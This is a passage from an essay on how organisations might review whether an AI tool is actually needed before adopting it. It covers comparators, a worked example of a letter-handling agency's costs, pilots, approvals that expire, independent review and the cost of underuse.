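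A review should also consider how the problem is worded. Watkins and Human (2022), in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people use the word "need" to shut out other options. Someone who says "I need coffee" has already ruled out tea. In a longer article, Human and Watkins (2022) separate a need from its satisfiers, the things that could meet it. A person who needs better nutrition could eat carrots or cauliflower. By the same logic, a review can examine a problem such as "we answer 20,000 letters late each year", whereas "we need an AI system for letters" already assumes the solution.

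Human and Watkins propose "needs-aware AI", in which developers identify the needs a system is meant to serve and future systems take needs into account in their own decisions. They accept that scholars disagree about what a need is, and say they are opening a discussion rather than proposing answers. Watkins and Human also warn that whoever defines needs has power, and that an AI system allowed to determine a patient's needs would have far more power than one that only lists options. An organisation should be similarly careful about letting a supplier's software report how much more of that software the organisation needs. Fuchs described the same conflict of interest in medicine, where the seller of care is also the buyer's chief adviser.

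### Measuring need against the alternatives

Watkins and Human favour defining a need as the gap between the results people want and the results they have. A review should measure this gap first, then estimate how much of it the tool would close compared with the best alternative. The gap alone can overstate the need for a particular tool, because the tool may not be able to close it. For example, chest X-ray software could not shorten the wait for a CT scan when no appointments were available.

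A measure of need must not rise simply because people use the tool, as token counts do. The heart attacks, strokes and broken hips that Delamater and colleagues counted meet this requirement. For an office, the number of late letters is a better measure than token counts, provided that staff do not control which letters count as late.

Human and Watkins stress that measuring need does not always require numbers. Interviews with a dozen users may be enough for a cheap tool, and may reveal needs that a count would miss, such as a radiologist's wish for a second check when reading images half asleep.

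Reviewers should set the comparators before anyone sees results, as NICE does in its scope. The comparators should include at least leaving things as they are, improving the existing process without AI, and the best rival tool. A hospital choosing an AI scribe should also compare it with a human one. If a tool intrudes on people's rights, reviewers should apply the stricter rule from the school cases and reject the tool if an adequate alternative intrudes less.

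An invented example shows how much the comparator matters. An agency answers 20,000 letters late each year. An AI tool costing $600,000 a year would prevent 40 per cent of these delays, or 8,000, at $75 per delay prevented. But many letters are late because applicants leave out information, and a redesigned form would halve the delays to 10,000. If the agency introduced the form first, the tool would prevent 40 per cent of those 10,000, or 4,000, at $150 each.

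Suppose also that the form costs $100,000 a year. Whether the agency should buy the tool then depends on how much a prompt reply is worth to the people who wrote.

| Option | Delays prevented | Yearly cost | Net benefit if a prompt reply is worth $100 | Net benefit if it is worth $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI tool only | 8,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
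| New form only | 10,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,900,000 |
| New form and AI tool | 14,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $2,100,000 |

A manager who compares the tool only with doing nothing will approve it whether a reply is worth $100 or $200. Compared with the form, the tool is worth buying at $200 a reply but not at $100, where it would leave the agency $200,000 worse off than the form alone. The supplier could make the tool worth buying at $100 a reply by cutting its price below $400,000.

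The example also assumes that the tool is equally good at preventing the delays that remain. If it worked mainly by chasing missing information, the form would already have prevented most of the delays the tool could prevent. A tool that prevented only 10 per cent of the remaining delays would cost $600 per delay prevented.

### Evidence and the power to refuse

The amount of evidence required should depend on how serious a mistake would be and how easily the organisation could undo it. NICE was more willing to accept imperfect evidence for fracture software, whose mistakes a specialist could still catch, than for chest X-ray software.

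The evidence should measure the result people care about, not just the step the tool speeds up. Goerss and colleagues describe evidence from breast screening in which AI helped find more cancers and shortened the time a radiologist spent on each image. But it also produced more false alarms, and checking them increased the radiologists' total workload. A hospital that timed only the reading would have wrongly concluded that it was saving labour.

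Good evidence can be inexpensive to collect. The LungIMPACT trial switched its alerts on and off on random days, and UW Health introduced its scribe in stages. The letter agency could introduce the form and then send a random half of its letters through the AI tool for three months. Without the tool, about 2,500 letters would be late in that time, or 1,250 in each half. If the tool works as the supplier promises, only about 750 would be late in the half that uses it, a difference that would be easy to detect.

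The burden of proof should fall on the proposer, so an unknown benefit should count as no benefit yet. This is the reverse of how Canada scores unknown risks. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for reviewing AI agents, rates the controls and other technical support an agent requires as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. A reviewer could use the same labels for evidence of benefit, to distinguish a tool that nobody has tested from one that has failed a test.

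Someone other than the sponsor should decide, whereas in Canada the programme's own senior official completes the assessment. Competitors and existing suppliers should be able to submit data but not to block or delay an application, because the record of certificate-of-need laws shows the danger that rivals who judge need will protect themselves. Inside a company, the decision could go to a manager whose own targets do not reward AI use, with the finance department checking the figures.

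Independence is of little use if reviewers lack time and skill. Iowa's health department had the resources for only two or three rigorous reviews a year. An organisation that cannot review ten proposals properly would do better to review two and let the low-stakes ones through on the screening form. Reviewing all ten badly would give every project official approval without establishing whether it is needed.

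A reviewer must also be able to reject a project. Canada's questionnaire and the Dutch discussion can both improve a project, but the sponsor can complete either and still go ahead. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that a senior official approve a summary of how each system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. A named person would then vouch for the system's effectiveness, but that person would still be the sponsor.

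### Approval that runs out

When the evidence is promising but thin, reviewers can approve a tool for a limited time, as NICE did for fracture software. Use of the tool then ends unless someone shows that it works, whereas a tool with open-ended approval stays in use until someone makes the effort to remove it.

The approval should state in advance what result would end it. Doctors came to feel that withholding plasma exchange was wrong, and clinicians in Wisconsin did not want to lose their AI scribes. Reviewers should count such feelings as evidence that people like a tool, but the feelings make it hard to set a fair standard once the tool is in use. The letter agency might decide before its trial to cancel the tool unless it prevents at least a quarter of the remaining delays.

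When a tool misses its target, reviewers could allow one repair and set a new date before requiring its removal. *The underuse of AI in the health sector* (Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of repair to a tool that sent doctors too many alerts. Its team tracked how often doctors acted on the alerts and changed the tool in response to complaints. The number of alerts fell and more doctors adopted the tool.

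It also has to remain practical to remove a tool. The contract should end when the approval does, so that the organisation isn't committed in advance, as UW Health was when it bought its scribe licences regardless of what the trial found. The organisation must also keep some ability to work without the tool, so it matters that radiology trainees still practise drawing. Canada's questionnaire includes a question on whether a non-automated alternative would be available if the system failed for a long period. The same alternative would let an organisation stop using a system that works but does little good.

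An assessment may still change nothing if nobody acts on it. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) discusses a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California, and treats an organisation's response to the evidence as the most important question. A rule that ends approval automatically would decide part of that response in advance.

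### General-purpose tools and needs that people discover

NICE reviewed the chest X-ray software for a known group of patients, but an AI assistant has many uses, such as writing a poem, summarising a contract or changing a customer's records. Reviewing the model would therefore reveal little about need. Cuneo and colleagues propose reviewing each use. They note that the same language model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent with authority to change them, and that testing the model cannot justify either. For each use, the organisation states the intended outcome, measurable conditions for success and a credible alternative, such as ordinary automation or people. It can approve the agent with limited permissions or withhold approval. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional bank and say its effect on real decisions still needs testing.

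An organisation could not review every question its staff ask an AI assistant. It could approve ordinary low-stakes uses as a group, under a spending cap, and require a separate review when staff want the assistant to make decisions about people or act in other systems. Some spending under the cap would be wasted, but a few dollars' worth of pointless emails would not justify the cost of a review.

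A deeper difficulty is that people often discover what they need by using something, as the Dutch hospital staff did. Human and Watkins agree that people and technology shape each other, and that AI gives people new ideas about what they might want to do. A review that required a precise problem statement before anyone tried the tool would favour needs people already recognise.

An exploratory pilot can answer most of this objection. A small group uses the tool for a fixed period without having to name a problem first, then reports what they did with it, what they stopped doing and what they would miss. The organisation requires a stated problem, a comparator and a measured benefit only when it wants to expand use. Shopify's practice of examining what its heaviest users did is a rough version of this. A pilot still creates habits and supporters, as Koenig warned about trials, so the group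 should be small enough that the pilot can end without serious disruption.

### Delay, incumbents and underuse

Review takes time, and established firms cope with it better than newcomers. In Tennessee, a competitor's challenge delayed a hospital for four years. Some of this delay is avoidable. Goerss and colleagues found that putting AI into a hospital commonly takes many months and can take over a year, so a review of a few weeks that runs alongside the technical work should add little delay. Reviewers could also have a deadline, and if they missed it, the applicant could start a limited pilot. Automatic full approval would reward reviewers for being slow and applicants for filing at busy times.

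Tools already in use benefit most when only new tools face review. Das and colleagues observe that attention to generative AI obscures older scoring and prediction systems that still shape public decisions. If the letter agency already runs an old sorting program, the review should compare it with the other options, and the agency should drop it if the form alone does better. Certificate-of-need laws, by contrast, let providers keep whatever they already owned.

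The strongest reason for caution about review is that people lose out when a useful tool arrives late or never. Pagallo and colleagues recall that in 2020 the European Parliament described the underuse of AI as a "major threat". They list many causes of underuse, including mistrust, poor infrastructure, lack of money, complicated purchasing rules and doctors' fear of legal liability. In a 2019 survey of French university hospitals that they cite, 81 per cent considered AI very important for hospitals, but 24 per cent said it was not really a priority for their own.

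Pagallo and colleagues define the cost of underuse as the productivity and quality that an AI-supported health system gains over one that uses little or no AI, minus the price of buying and maintaining the technology. They say research on this cost is in its infancy. Their figures, such as 15 cents for every dollar spent on outpatient visits in the United States, concern health services in general.

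Their definition requires nearly the same calculation as a need test. To know what a hospital loses by not using AI, someone has to estimate what the AI would achieve compared with the alternative and subtract its cost. An advocate who says a tool is underused should therefore welcome the comparison. However, the definition leaves out improvements a hospital could make without AI, and in the letter example this omission would make the tool look more valuable than it is.

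The objection does expose a bias in most reviews, because officials get blamed for harmful approvals and rarely for refusals. Reviewers could correct for this by recording the cost of waiting. If a prompt reply is worth $200, the letter agency loses about $17,000 for each month it delays adding the tool to the form. If a prompt reply is worth $100, the agency saves the same amount by waiting. Review is itself overused when it takes six months and causes a larger loss than it prevents.

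Reviewers can also look for underuse directly. A hospital could publish a list of problems, such as patients who wait longest or conditions that doctors miss, and invite solutions of any kind, instead of waiting for suppliers to propose tools. Wright and colleagues recommended this order for health needs assessment. Starting with problems would help people like the woman with undiagnosed dementia, who will never ask for a tool.

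Review might even increase the use of good tools, since lack of trust is one reason people avoid AI. Pagallo and colleagues report that doctors accept AI more readily when they see tangible benefits. But greater trust will not help a small hospital that needs funding to buy the tool or connect it to its records.

### Before, during or after deployment

Canada and the European Union's AI Act both scale reviews to risk, which saves effort. But a tool's risk doesn't show whether it is needed. A harmless tool can be a waste of money, as many of the tasks behind the token leaderboards were, and a risky tool can be badly needed. The depth of a review should therefore also depend on cost and the availability of alternatives.

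Limited pilots produce the best evidence of benefit because they test the tool on the organisation's own work. They are less useful for detecting rare harms, which may not appear among a few hundred cases. Enthusiastic volunteers can also make a tool look better than it will be for everyone else, but randomly choosing who gets the tool solves this problem.

Reviewing AI after deployment catches changes that no earlier test could, including software updates and new uses. But if it is the only review, it can come too late for a fair comparison, as Britain may find with chest X-ray software. Each of the three methods works best for different kinds of use.

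| Use of AI | Suitable review |
|---|---|
| Staff draft routine emails with an assistant the company already has | Spending cap, with a yearly check of cost against reported benefit |
| An agency wants a tool to speed up its replies to letters | Stated problem, non-AI comparator, randomised pilot and an end date |
| Software would identify people or help decide their benefits | Full review before launch, with a decision-maker outside the programme |
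| A tool is already routine but nobody has tested its benefit | Switching it off for randomly chosen days or teams, if that is safe |

In an emergency, hospitals may have to use a tool before reviewing it. If patients are dying and no treatment works, as with TTP in the 1970s, doctors can reasonably try a promising one right away, provided they record the results from the first patient onward.

### Where need is the wrong question

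Need-based review suits organisations that spend other people's money or make decisions about other people. It is a poor fit for an adult buying an AI tool for her own use, because she bears most of the consequences, can stop when she likes, and does not owe anyone proof that the tool is better than the alternatives. If a regulator refused her the tool because she wanted it but did not need it, the same rule would ban most consumer goods.

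Watkins and Human would still regret a future in which AI served only wants and cravings, and they are right that sales figures do not show whether a product benefits people. That is a reason for developers and independent researchers to measure what happens to users, but it doesn't justify requiring a permit for each purchase. Ordinary consumer law can deal with false claims and dangerous products without requiring buyers to show a need.

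The case for review returns when a tool may harm people other than the person who chose it. A voice-cloning tool may please its owner but also help criminals impersonate other people's relatives. Children are less free than adults to refuse a tool, particularly at school, and employees may also have little choice. If an employee pays for a chatbot at home, the decision is hers, but if her employer gives her the same chatbot and sets a weekly target for using it, the employer should be able to say what the target is for.
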